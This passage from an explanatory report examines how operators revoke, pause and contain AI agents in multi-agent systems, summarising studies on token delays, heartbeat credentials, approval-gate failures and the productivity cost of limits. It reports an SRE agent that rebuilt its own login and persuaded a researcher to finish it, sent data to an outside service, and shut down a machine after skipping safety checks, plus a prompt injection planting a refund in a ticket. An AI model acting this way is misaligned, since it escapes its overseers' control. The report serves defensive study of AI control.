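If the operator revokes the shared price checker, the review and the audit both lose it. Replacing it with a separate checker for each job would make the next revocation simpler. Each checker would have one parent, so an ordinary cascade would revoke only the agents it should, and a hostile contract couldn't reach the audit through a shared helper. However, the company would have to run an extra agent, and the two checkers couldn't reuse each other's work. For helpers that an orchestrator can start on demand, this is probably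 better than VERA, which is more useful for agents that several jobs or companies have to share.

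## When has a revoked agent really stopped?

An agent can keep acting after an operator revokes it. A service may still accept its token, an action may already be under way, or a message it sent earlier may be waiting in a queue. The agent has stopped only when no service will carry out another action on its authority. Neither a revocation record in the identity system nor the end of the agent's process proves that.

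### How many more calls can it make?

Many services check a token's signature and expiry time but don't check with the issuer whether the token has been revoked, so a revoked agent can keep using those services until its token expires. If a compromised agent makes 30 calls a minute and the operator revokes it just after it receives a 15-minute token, it can still make 30 × 15 = 450 calls. If the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life, the average is 225.

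The attacker also has the time before the revocation, so the full exposure is:

calls = calls per minute × (minutes to detect and decide + minutes until services refuse)

The first delay can be the longer one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's rules from August 2026 halt a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent making 30 calls a minute could make 900 in that time.

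Automatic detection can be faster. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a gateway that offered attacking agents a fake credential as bait and revoked any agent that used it. Three agents used the fake credential, after 39, 54 and 59 seconds. The gateway refused their 58 later requests, while other agents kept their access. In another run, however, a legitimate agent used the bait even though it already had the correct key, and it lost its access.

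Shorter tokens reduce the second delay. Heartbeats, which are short signed messages that a parent agent sends every few seconds, can reduce it further:

| Method | Longest delay after revocation | Calls at 30 a minute | Renewals or heartbeats per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 60 minutes | 1,800 | 1 |
| 15-minute token | 15 minutes | 450 | 4 |
| Five-minute token | 5 minutes | 150 | 12 |
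| One-minute token | 1 minute | 30 | 60 |
| Heartbeat every ten seconds | 40 seconds | 20 | 360 |

Frequent renewals add little traffic, but they make agents more dependent on the server that issues the tokens. Suppose the server fails for five minutes, and agents renew their tokens only at expiry, at evenly spread times. About a third of the agents with 15-minute tokens would lose access during the outage, as would all agents with tokens that last five minutes or less.

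A service could instead check with the issuer on every call whether the token has been revoked. This cuts the delay to almost nothing while the network works. If the issuer doesn't answer, the service must either refuse healthy agents or risk accepting a revoked one.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a credential that works only while the agent's parent keeps confirming it:

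1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a message containing the number of the current ten-second interval and sends it to its children.
2. When a child makes a request, it attaches the latest heartbeat and signs the request with its own key.
3. The service checks both signatures and confirms that the child belongs to that parent.
4. The service compares the heartbeat's interval number with its own clock, and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three intervals old.

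The service needs only the parent's public key and a clock, so it can do all this without contacting a central server. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too. A heartbeat for the interval that begins at 10:00:00 remains valid for the next three intervals, until 10:00:40, which explains the 40-second limit. If the service's clock is slow, the limit grows by the size of the error.

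Deochake tested this with five agents running on GPT-4o-mini. After the orchestrator stopped, agents with one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens would have worked for almost another hour. Agents that needed heartbeats to keep their access made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more, within the 20-second limit set by the configuration. Both groups made about four calls a second, so heartbeats didn't slow the agents down before access ended. At that rate, an hour would allow about 14,000 calls.

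Another agent followed an instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. All ten of its later calls failed because the service controlled access. In a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, stopping the one at the top cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

Deochake's main figure is a 90-fold reduction in the delay between revoking an agent and stopping it, from one hour, the lifetime of the token used for comparison, to 40 seconds. The reduction is about 22-fold if the token lasts 15 minutes. There may be no reduction compared with a service that checks with the issuer on every call, unless the network fails.

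The heartbeats use little bandwidth. Each is 168 bytes, so 1,000 agents together use less than 17 kilobytes a second. Outages are a bigger problem. If heartbeats stop arriving altogether, every healthy agent loses access within 40 seconds. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats at random, though, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of legitimate requests, because an agent loses access only after missing several heartbeats in a row.

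A parent can hand out heartbeats in advance to cover a short outage, but this also lets a revoked group keep working longer. If the children already hold heartbeats for the next 30 seconds when the operator stops the parent, they can keep working for up to 70 seconds.

Heartbeats are also less reliable for stopping one child. To revoke only reader 14, the orchestrator would stop sending heartbeats to it but not to the others. But all the children of one parent receive the same heartbeat, so another compromised reader could pass it on to reader 14. The file server should therefore also keep reader 14 on a list of revoked agents.

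An attacker who steals the key that signs the heartbeats can keep producing them. Deochake relies on secure hardware to protect that key. If the orchestrator is compromised, its software will keep sending heartbeats even if no one steals the key, until someone notices and stops it.

Some systems use heartbeats only for monitoring. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a server marks an agent unreachable if the agent sends nothing for 2.5 of its heartbeat intervals. This doesn't withdraw any credentials, so an "unreachable" agent may still be sending emails.

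### What pause, cancel and timeout promise

An operator may also try to stop an agent through its framework, by pausing it for approval, cancelling its run or setting a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls prevent further actions. No framework formally guarantees that they do, so Khan inferred the expected behaviour from the controls' names, their documentation and practical guidance.

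Khan tested LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI, using small programs with no language model. Each tool logged its action when it took effect, which showed whether the action came before or after the stop.

| Control | What an operator would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | No sensitive action happens before the decision | Another action in the same step went ahead in all five frameworks that ask for approval in advance |
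| Reject | The rejected action never happens | In the same five, it could already have happened |
| Resume | Completed actions don't happen again | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action |
| Cancel | Nothing more happens | An action could still finish in all six |
| Timeout | Nothing more happens after the deadline | Actions finished after the reported timeout in both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework |

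CrewAI handled timeouts differently, letting the late action finish before reporting that time had run out. It wasn't part of the approval test, because it asks for human review only after a tool has run.

The approval failure is the most serious. Suppose the orchestrator asks permission to email the report and, in the same step, changes a supplier's bank details. The framework pauses the email but lets the bank change finish. The head of purchasing may then reject the whole plan, but the bank details will already have changed.

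Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request happened during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path happened during the pause, nor did any of the 331 unrelated actions scheduled for later steps. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid this failure by placing every sensitive action after the approval instead of in the same step.

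Cancelling a tool call often doesn't stop the tool. The framework stops waiting for it, but the tool keeps running in the background. Frameworks can avoid this. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt.

### How often the sibling action gets through

To see whether real models trigger the approval failure, Khan ran four of them through LangGraph, with the approval request on one branch and a sensitive action on another. The action happened during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

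| Model | Runs in which the action happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

The action got through every time a model proposed it in the same turn as a harmless lookup. The differences between the models therefore reflect how often each one proposed that combination, not how well LangGraph contained the action.

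Khan chose three tasks that were likely to produce the combination, so the rate of 215 in 1,200 isn't an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary work. On a separate customer-service benchmark, two models proposed sensitive actions in 71 turns and never combined one with a lookup. The task matters a lot, though. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and announcing it, the model proposed both at once in all 500 runs.

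These frequencies matter less if an attacker controls the agent, because the attacker can choose the combination. Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket and ran four models on the ticket 100 times each. The models proposed the refund alongside lookups in 121 of the 400 runs, and all 121 refunds went out during the pause.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework has three options when a sensitive action and an approval request share a step. It can make the action wait for approval, which gives up some parallel work, let the action through without waiting, or send every action to a separate checkpoint that tracks the pause for approval. Khan built such a checkpoint, SoundGate, as a program outside the framework.

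Each tool submits its action to SoundGate and proceeds only if the gate releases it. The gate holds an action that needs approval and permanently blocks one that a person has rejected. It never releases the same action twice, and it blocks every action from a cancelled run, even one that a background tool submits late. When Khan sent the actions from the 1,200 live runs through the gate, none happened during a pause.

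The gate released all 20 legitimate writes in 20 customer-service conversations that lasted about half a minute each. It took a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write. That time doesn't include how long a person would need to decide, because the test approved each write automatically.

The gate can stop only actions that pass through it, so a tool that a developer forgets to connect bypasses it without warning. The operator can prevent this with operating-system rules that let tools contact only the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error instead. Tools that act through shared files or other programs on the same machine need further restrictions.

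The operator also has to mark the right actions as sensitive. If only the email were marked, SoundGate would still release the change of bank details during the pause, because it holds individual actions, not the whole run. It can't recall an action it has already released. If the gate fails, the tools must not act, which stops healthy agents too.

Even a small gate is hard to build correctly. While testing the gate during development, Khan found that an agent could resubmit a held action as one that needed no approval. The gate would release the action, and a later approval could release it again. Khan fixed this and used formal methods to check a model of the gate's rules.

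### Six stages from the issuer to the last effect

A single gate can refuse a revoked agent as soon as it learns of the revocation. Larger systems have many enforcement points, or gateways, and each may keep its own copy of the agent's permissions. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's software queues a signed notice.
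3. A receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver verifies the notice and stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent and confirms that it has done so.
6. None of the agent's actions takes effect during a fixed observation period.

The first four stages can't show that the agent has stopped. After storing the notice, a receiver might pass it to all its gateways, or its connection to one gateway might fail. The evidence up to stage 4 is identical in both cases, but in the second the agent can still act through the gateway that didn't get the notice.

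Liu and colleagues created this fault in a system of 16 cloud machines with eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. They blocked only the connection from the second receiver to its gateways. That receiver reported success and stored the notice, but 112 of 225 later calls still took effect, all through its four gateways. After the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

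The researchers repeated the test 30 times on each of two separately built systems and got the same counts every time, because they had assigned 112 of the calls to the affected gateways in advance. If the receiver had been responsible for only one gateway, about an eighth of the calls would have taken effect. The test is good evidence of what this fault does, but it doesn't measure how often the fault occurs.

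They also revoked a live agent's access while it worked on file and database tasks. They used GPT-4.1 mini on ten tasks and ran each task twice under each condition:

| Condition | Later calls | Calls allowed | Changes to files or databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateways enforced the revocation | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| A receiver stored the notice, but the gateways didn't enforce it | 344 | 344 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls when the gateways refused them, probably because it gave up, so the last two columns are more informative than the number of attempts. The agent rarely completed its assigned task in any condition, but it still made changes after the revocation in 16 of the 20 runs with the fault.

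Sending the revocation notice by a second route may not help. In another test, the issuer's software had already marked the notice as delivered when the receiver failed to pass it on, so the software had nothing left to send. A better design would keep the notice pending until the gateways confirm that they are enforcing it. Meanwhile, the operator could pause high-impact actions or make the gateways check with the issuer on every call.

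A revocation notice has no effect on a gateway it never reaches. Heartbeats would avoid this fault, because a gateway refuses any agent that can't present a recent one.

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that reports a revocation as complete only when every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed it and independent records show no further effects. If an action still takes effect, the monitor keeps the violation on record even if the missing confirmation arrives later. The result covers only the listed gateways, the expected calls and the observation period, so the agent could still act through a gateway left off the list.

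### Work that outlives the agent

Even if every gateway refuses new calls, work the agent started earlier may continue. Zhu and Wang give an example in which a job puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the job, revokes its token and sees its process end. But the message is still in the queue, so a remote worker can pick it up and complete the reservation.

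Zhu and Wang call the point at which this can no longer happen "root-scoped quiescence". In the contract system, the root would be the review request from the head of purchasing, and quiescence would mean that nothing new can take effect on that request's authority. Work for other roots can continue, including work by an agent that several jobs share.

Their procedure has four main steps:

1. A central ledger retires the root's authority, so nobody can issue or delegate more of it. The ledger also fixes the list of providers to check and messages to trace.
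2. Each provider installs a fence, which refuses any later action that relies on the retired authority.
3. Each provider accounts for relevant actions it accepted before its fence and issues a signed receipt for each.
4. The software matches every message between providers with one outcome: the recipient accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.

The fences are necessary because the ledger can't stop every provider at the same instant. An action may reach a mail service after the ledger has retired the authority but before the service has installed its fence. The service may accept that action, but it must issue a receipt for it.

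Matching the messages also catches a message that the providers' reports can omit even when each report is true. One provider may report that it has no unfinished work just before it sends a message, and a second may report the same just before the message arrives.

The procedure ends with one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every provider has a fence, and the evidence accounts for all the relevant work and messages.
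- **Not-Quiescent:** the evidence shows that something can still act, such as a message in a queue.
- **Indeterminate:** some evidence is missing or contradictory, so nobody can tell.

An Indeterminate verdict doesn't become Quiescent without new evidence, no matter how long the operator waits. This rule is sensible, but it could leave many operators without a clear answer. Suppose the mailer has scheduled an email for tomorrow, and the mail provider can't find or block emails that relied on the mailer's old authority. The operator can shut down the mailer and still not know whether the email will go out.

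The evidence for this design is mostly mathematical. Zhu and Wang prove that the procedure never gives a false Quiescent verdict if their assumptions hold, including that the list of providers is complete and that each fence works. Their test suite has only 17 cases, which ran on local software with no real providers and used harmless test records as the actions.

In five of the cases, a worker had already scheduled an action before the operator intervened. Cancelling the work failed to stop the action in the two cases that relied on it, and retiring the authority without a fence failed in the one case that tested it. Adding a fence stopped the action in the other two. All 17 cases gave the expected results, which is evidence that the software follows its own rules. It remains untested whether real queues, mail services and payment systems could supply the necessary fences and receipts.

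An agent's permissions determine how much of this work an operator needs to do. Reader 14 may act directly on only one file server, so one fence there would cover its direct actions, but the operator would still have to deal with the summary it had already written. The mailer needs a fence at the mail provider as well. An agent that can schedule jobs or start work at other companies needs a fence at every service where that work might continue.

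## What do these limits cost in usefulness?

Limits on agents have five main drawbacks. The enforcement software takes computing time, agents fail at tasks when the limits forbid normal steps, subagents lack useful information, fewer agents can work in parallel, and people have to write rules and approve exceptions. The contract system would lose little usefulness because reading one contract and filling in one form requires very little access, but an agent investigating a slow website could lose much more.

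### Fast checks and expensive refusals

Muruaga's software takes a median of 0.05 milliseconds to decide on a tool call, and 99% of decisions take no more than 0.24 milliseconds. The check for forbidden combinations accounts for about 1.6 microseconds of that. Muruaga measured these times on an idle machine with a laptop processor, and they exclude the model, the network, and the time to fetch rules or save logs elsewhere. An agent that made 200 tool calls would wait only about ten milliseconds in total for decisions.

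Isolation is slower when it adds model calls, as in IsolateGPT, which took about twice as long on requests that needed several apps.

None of the decision times include what happens after a refusal, so an enforcement point that refused every call would look just as fast. The software can refuse a call in microseconds, but the agent may then spend an hour looking for another way to do the job.

### Tasks that agents can't finish

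Muruaga measured the cost of refused work by running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 AgentDojo combinations of a user's task and an attack. In the strict setting, the software refused every action that needed a person's approval. In the interactive setting, a simulated person approved actions that were missing only that approval. The table shows how often the agent completed the user's task:

| Type of work | Combinations | No limits | Strict | With simulated approval |
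|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 560 | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 144 | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 140 | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 105 | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Overall, the completion rate was about 84% without limits. It fell by 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and by 8.6 points with simulated approval. Even the smaller drop means that about one in ten runs that would have succeeded without limits failed. The simulation leaves out the time a real person would take to answer and the mistakes they would make.

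The losses varied a lot by type of work. Once a person could approve actions, travel tasks lost almost nothing, but Slack tasks still lost 13 points. This is probably because chat work often involves reading something in one place and posting it in another, which a rule about combinations can flag as a leak.

Before the final runs, Muruaga corrected software defects and unworkable rules in these same domains. That is a fair way to measure the design's unavoidable loss of usefulness, but a company's first set of rules would contain similar mistakes, so it would probably lose more at first.

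Muruaga also compared the system with Progent, which checks each tool call against a written policy. Both used the same model and handwritten policies, and neither let any of the attacks succeed. Progent completed 88.5% of workspace tasks and 59.7% of banking tasks, while Muruaga's system completed 86.7% and 58.8%. The weighted difference was 1.6 points in Progent's favour, within the two-point margin that Muruaga had set in advance for calling them equivalent. The test used an older version of Progent, and Muruaga ran both systems. Still, two quite different sets of rules reduced task completion by about the same amount, which suggests that much of the loss comes from restricting these tasks at all.

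Some refusals are mistakes. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system with both a policy gate and a sandbox, which at first seemed to refuse 11 of 54 harmless tasks. Five were errors in the test, which had treated reading as writing. The other six happened because the gate allowed agents to write in the workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder. An operator who looked only at the gate's log would have found no wrongful refusals.

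*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence on refused work. It tested 12 coding agents, including ones running on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 89 command-line tasks with three tries each. In the open setting, the agents had administrator rights, full internet access and a writable filesystem. In the strictest setting, they ran as ordinary users, could write to only a few folders, and could reach only a fixed list of about 200 internet domains.

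The strict policy lowered the success rates of all 12 agents by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised their average cost per task by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost, so an operator would need both measures to judge it fairly.

Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strict policy because they required something it prohibited. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone caused 5.6 points of that 7.4-point loss. The agents rarely gave up early, and most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution.

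The losses were concentrated in certain tasks:

| Tasks | Success without limits | Success under the strict policy | Cost compared with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 whose standard solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| 32 that needed a different solution | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |

In the two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues examined most closely, almost all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code after the policy blocked the usual method. An operator can therefore predict much of the cost by checking whether the usual way of doing a job still works under the limits.

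The agents in this test were not told about the policy and saw only ordinary error messages. A clear refusal that named a permitted alternative might prevent much of the wasted effort. It would also help an attacker probe for gaps, though a determined attacker could learn most of this by trial and error.

About a third of the runs under the strict policy included at least one blocked action, and runs that hit the network limits averaged 10.5 blocked connections. Refused requests are therefore a less reliable sign that an agent is compromised. Ten forbidden requests from a contract reader are suspicious, but a coding agent that makes as many may just be trying to install a program, so the threshold for automatic revocation has to depend on the job.

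Other controls can reduce usefulness far more. The output monitor in Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests let only 20% of benign tasks finish, and a cascade can stop healthy agents that still have valid authority.

### Context that subagents don't receive

In June 2025, two AI companies published apparently opposite advice about dividing work among agents. One was Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Cognition's Yan (2025) argued for sharing each agent's full history. In Yan's example, two subagents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Giving both agents the original request wouldn't fully solve this, because neither can see the other's choices about style.

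A day later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reported that an orchestrator with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. Each subagent searched in its own context and returned only the most important findings. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many, so much of the improvement may have come from the extra computing.

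The two companies disagreed less than it seemed. Anthropic warned against using several agents when they all need the same context, and Yan saw a use for subagents that only answer well-defined questions.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical version of Yan's concern. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent would see, and *M* the messages that agents write from *C* and pass on:

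1. *M* comes only from *C*, so it can't contain any information about *Y* that *C* lacks.
2. In symbols, *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality.
3. An agent with *C* could always write *M* itself and then answer from *M*, so any method that works with *M* is also available with *C*.
4. The lowest possible error rate with *C* is therefore no higher than with *M*.

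The argument assumes that the single agent uses everything in its context perfectly. Real models overlook details in long contexts, so a good summary can help. In tests with equal reasoning budgets, a single agent matched or beat five multi-agent designs on multi-step questions, except at the smallest budget. The tests used older models, such as Gemini 2.5, and questions with short factual answers.

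By this reasoning, a single agent that reads all 20 contracts would be the best informed but would also have the largest blast radius. The inequality doesn't show how much the separate readers lose. If the report needs only prices, dates and liability terms, a form with those fields may lose nothing. But if two contracts each promise a different supplier exclusive rights, neither reader can see the conflict, and the form has no field for it.

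Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, measured what agents gain from one another's work. Their system, ScaleMAS, has a shared store where agents publish notes and search for notes by others. They ran four agents with the shared store, then gave each agent a private store instead:

| Task | Shared notes | Private notes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
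| Answering questions from web documents | 55.1% | 46.8% | 8.3 points |
| Repairing software | 80.0% | 71.6% | 8.4 points |
| Proving theorems | 42.0% | 38.0% | 4.0 points |
| Finding contradictions in documentation | 10.0% | 6.6% | 3.4 points |

This directly measures how much isolation reduces usefulness, since the number of agents stayed the same. The agents ran on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, so the losses could differ for leading models.

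A shared store also gives planted text a way to spread. ScaleMAS limits how many notes each search returns, but it ranks notes partly by how often other notes cite them, and it doesn't show who wrote them. An attacker who controls several agents might be able to promote a false note by having them cite it. Qi and colleagues tested agents that crashed or dropped out, which are much easier to handle than agents that lie.

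Withholding context can even improve the work. In a follow-up, *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that Cognition's code reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin proposes, and about 58% of them are severe. Yan thinks separate context helps partly because the model has less to keep track of, and partly because the reviewer can question instructions that the first agent accepted. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer with shared context, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

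By contrast, when Cognition let a cheaper model ask a stronger one for advice, it found it best to give the stronger model a copy of the cheaper one's full context. Cai and colleagues warn about this kind of full inheritance, because any planted text is copied too. An operator who needs this kind of advice could give the adviser the full context but no tools.

Yan concludes more broadly that Cognition gets the best results when several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. This fits well with containment, because if only one agent needs write permission, removing it from the others reduces usefulness very little.

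### Fewer agents working in parallel

A cap on fan-out matters most for work that divides easily. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four multi-agent arrangements in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, adding an orchestrator and subagents raised the average score by 80.8%, from 0.349 to 0.631.

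On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could make an item in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The groups divided these steps among agents and spent much of their budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explained 37% of the variation in results. The AI models they tested are also old now, and a better one may pass the threshold on its own on tasks where extra agents used to help.

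Making subagents communicate only through an orchestrator, which is easier to monitor than direct messages between them, does not consistently reduce performance. In the same experiments, this restriction gave the best results of all on financial analysis. On web browsing, however, agents that went through an orchestrator improved on a single agent by only 0.2%, compared with 9.2% for agents that messaged one another directly.

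Qi and colleagues tested larger groups with the same small model and the shared store:

| Number of agents | Answering questions from web documents | Finding contradictions in documentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 55.1% | 10.0% |
| 8 | 60.0% | 23.1% |
| 16 | 65.3% | 29.4% |
| 128 | Not tested | 50.9% |

A cap of four agents would keep more than half of the improvement that 16 agents gave on the web questions, but less than a quarter on the contradictions. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 and a harder set of documents, going from one agent to eight raised the share of contradictions found from 10.6% to 57.5%. But adding agents wasn't enough by itself, since two other multi-agent designs never found more than 7% of the contradictions with the small model, even with 128 agents.

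These gains look larger than those of Kim and colleagues partly because each extra agent in ScaleMAS added computing, while Kim and colleagues divided a fixed computing budget among the agents. An operator who already has a tight total budget therefore gives up less by also capping fan-out.

A cap on subagents can slow the work as well as lower its quality. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions by running three to five subagents at once and letting each use several tools in parallel. But its early agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. A cap would have made those runs cheaper without making the answers worse.

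### Writing rules and approving exceptions

Muruaga's rule lists for AgentDojo are short. The workspace domain needed seven forbidden pairs and eight forbidden sequences for 32 tools, and banking needed five pairs and three sequences for 13 tools. Travel needed seven rules in total for 28 tools, and Slack needed five for 11. Muruaga argues that the number of rules depends on how many outcomes the operator wants to prevent, not on the number of tools, and the counts for travel and Slack fit that pattern.

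But the number of rules understates the work, because someone also has to give every tool an action type, list the harmful outcomes, work out which actions lead to each one, and teach the software to recognise what a user's request allows. Muruaga proposes checking the result with a coverage score, the share of listed outcomes that the rules prevent. The workspace rules scored 100%, but the score doesn't account for outcomes that nobody thought to list.

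Approvals take up people's time for as long as the system runs. Muruaga suggests setting the threshold so that the approval burden stays below 15%. If that means 15% of actions, an agent that makes 200 calls while investigating a fault would interrupt someone 30 times.

Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, illustrates this trade-off. An agent with standing credentials, which it holds all the time, can fix a fault at night without waking anyone, but an attacker who controls the agent can use them too. Requiring a person to approve every change is safer. However, Microsoft objects in an August 2026 account that the person is then "still operating the system one click at a time".

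Microsoft describes four incidents that changed its design, none of which involved an attacker:

- When its GitHub token expired, the agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login process, persuaded a researcher to complete it, and saved the new tokens.
- The agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's password or key in some code and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it.
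- It shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of five safety checks, because the situation resembled an earlier one.

Microsoft moved the agent's tools into a microVM that can connect only to approved network destinations. It keeps the real credentials outside the microVM, much as Sweeney's delegation server keeps them away from the agent. A tool such as Git receives only a handle that works once, for one tool call, destination and operation. As the request leaves, a proxy that the agent can't change swaps the handle for a real, short-lived credential.

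This limit improves safety with little loss of usefulness, because the agent can keep using ordinary tools and nobody has to approve each login. It would have prevented the GitHub incident but not the shutdown of the virtual machine, since the agent had valid access for that.

Microsoft still relies on people for such actions. Its current rule lets the agent read without approval, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. Microsoft is building a separate guard that would let low-risk changes go ahead without approval, based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Its product documentation also describes an Autonomous mode for work patterns the customer trusts. That doesn't quite match the rule that a person must approve every change, so it is unclear how many changes now happen without approval.

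Exceptions depend on the right person being available. If Microsoft's SRE Agent lacks a permission, only a user with the SRE Agent Administrator role can temporarily lend it theirs, and the action still fails if that administrator lacks the permission too. An engineer on call at night without that role can see the request but can't grant it.

Microsoft's account gives no figures for repair times, the number of approvals, or how often people approved the wrong action. It supports the claim that outside limits can make autonomy safer, but it can't show how much human work those limits save.

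### Can an operator scope an open-ended task?

Supporters of strict limits can argue that a limited agent should be compared with one that waits for approval or has no access at all, since few companies would let an unrestricted agent change their live systems unsupervised. If a limit reliably rules out the worst outcomes, a company can drop many of those approvals. It might then be reasonable to accept a loss of 8.6 points on AgentDojo in exchange for an agent that can work through the night.

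Critics can argue that writing a list of permissions requires predicting what the work will need, and some work is unpredictable. Anthropic makes this point about research, where each finding changes what to look for next. The coding tests also support it, since 39 of the 89 tasks were either impossible under the strict policy or needed an unusual solution.

The effects a task should have are often easier to predict than the information it will need. With the slow website, the operator at least knows that the agent has no reason to delete the customer database or email a stranger. The operator could therefore let the agent read broadly, block it from sending data outside the company, and require approval for changes, which is close to Microsoft's current rule.

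This approach works less well when the investigation requires changes, such as restarting a server to see whether the fault disappears. It also fails for an agent that needs both confidential files and the open web, because a search query can leak a secret. The operator could split that job between one agent that searches the web without access to the files and another that reads the files without internet access. The second agent could still use the first one's findings, but the first couldn't tailor its searches to the files' contents.

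### Why the benchmarks don't settle the question

AgentDojo tests a single agent with a known set of tools, and Davidovich and colleagues also tested single agents. Muruaga's 99 delegation tests involve chains, but they check whether the software correctly allows or refuses each action, not whether the chain finishes useful work. Kim and colleagues and Qi and colleagues tested groups of agents, but without attackers or credentials that narrow at each delegation.

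The losses might build up along a chain. Suppose three agents work in sequence, and limits reduce each one's chance of success by a tenth. If their failures are independent, the chain will succeed about 73% as often as it would without limits (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With five agents, the figure falls to 59%.

The real loss could also be much smaller. Splitting a job makes each part more predictable, so an operator can limit a contract-reading agent's permissions and almost never block legitimate work. If a part fails, the orchestrator can give it to another agent. Multiplying AgentDojo's average loss by the length of a chain would leave out both effects.

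A better experiment would run the same chain with the same model and total budget, adding one limit at a time. It would record how much work the agents finished, how many minutes people spent on rules and approvals, and what a compromised agent could reach at each stage. For the contract system, it should include the two contracts with conflicting exclusive rights, because scoring only the individual summaries would miss the main drawback of keeping the readers apart.
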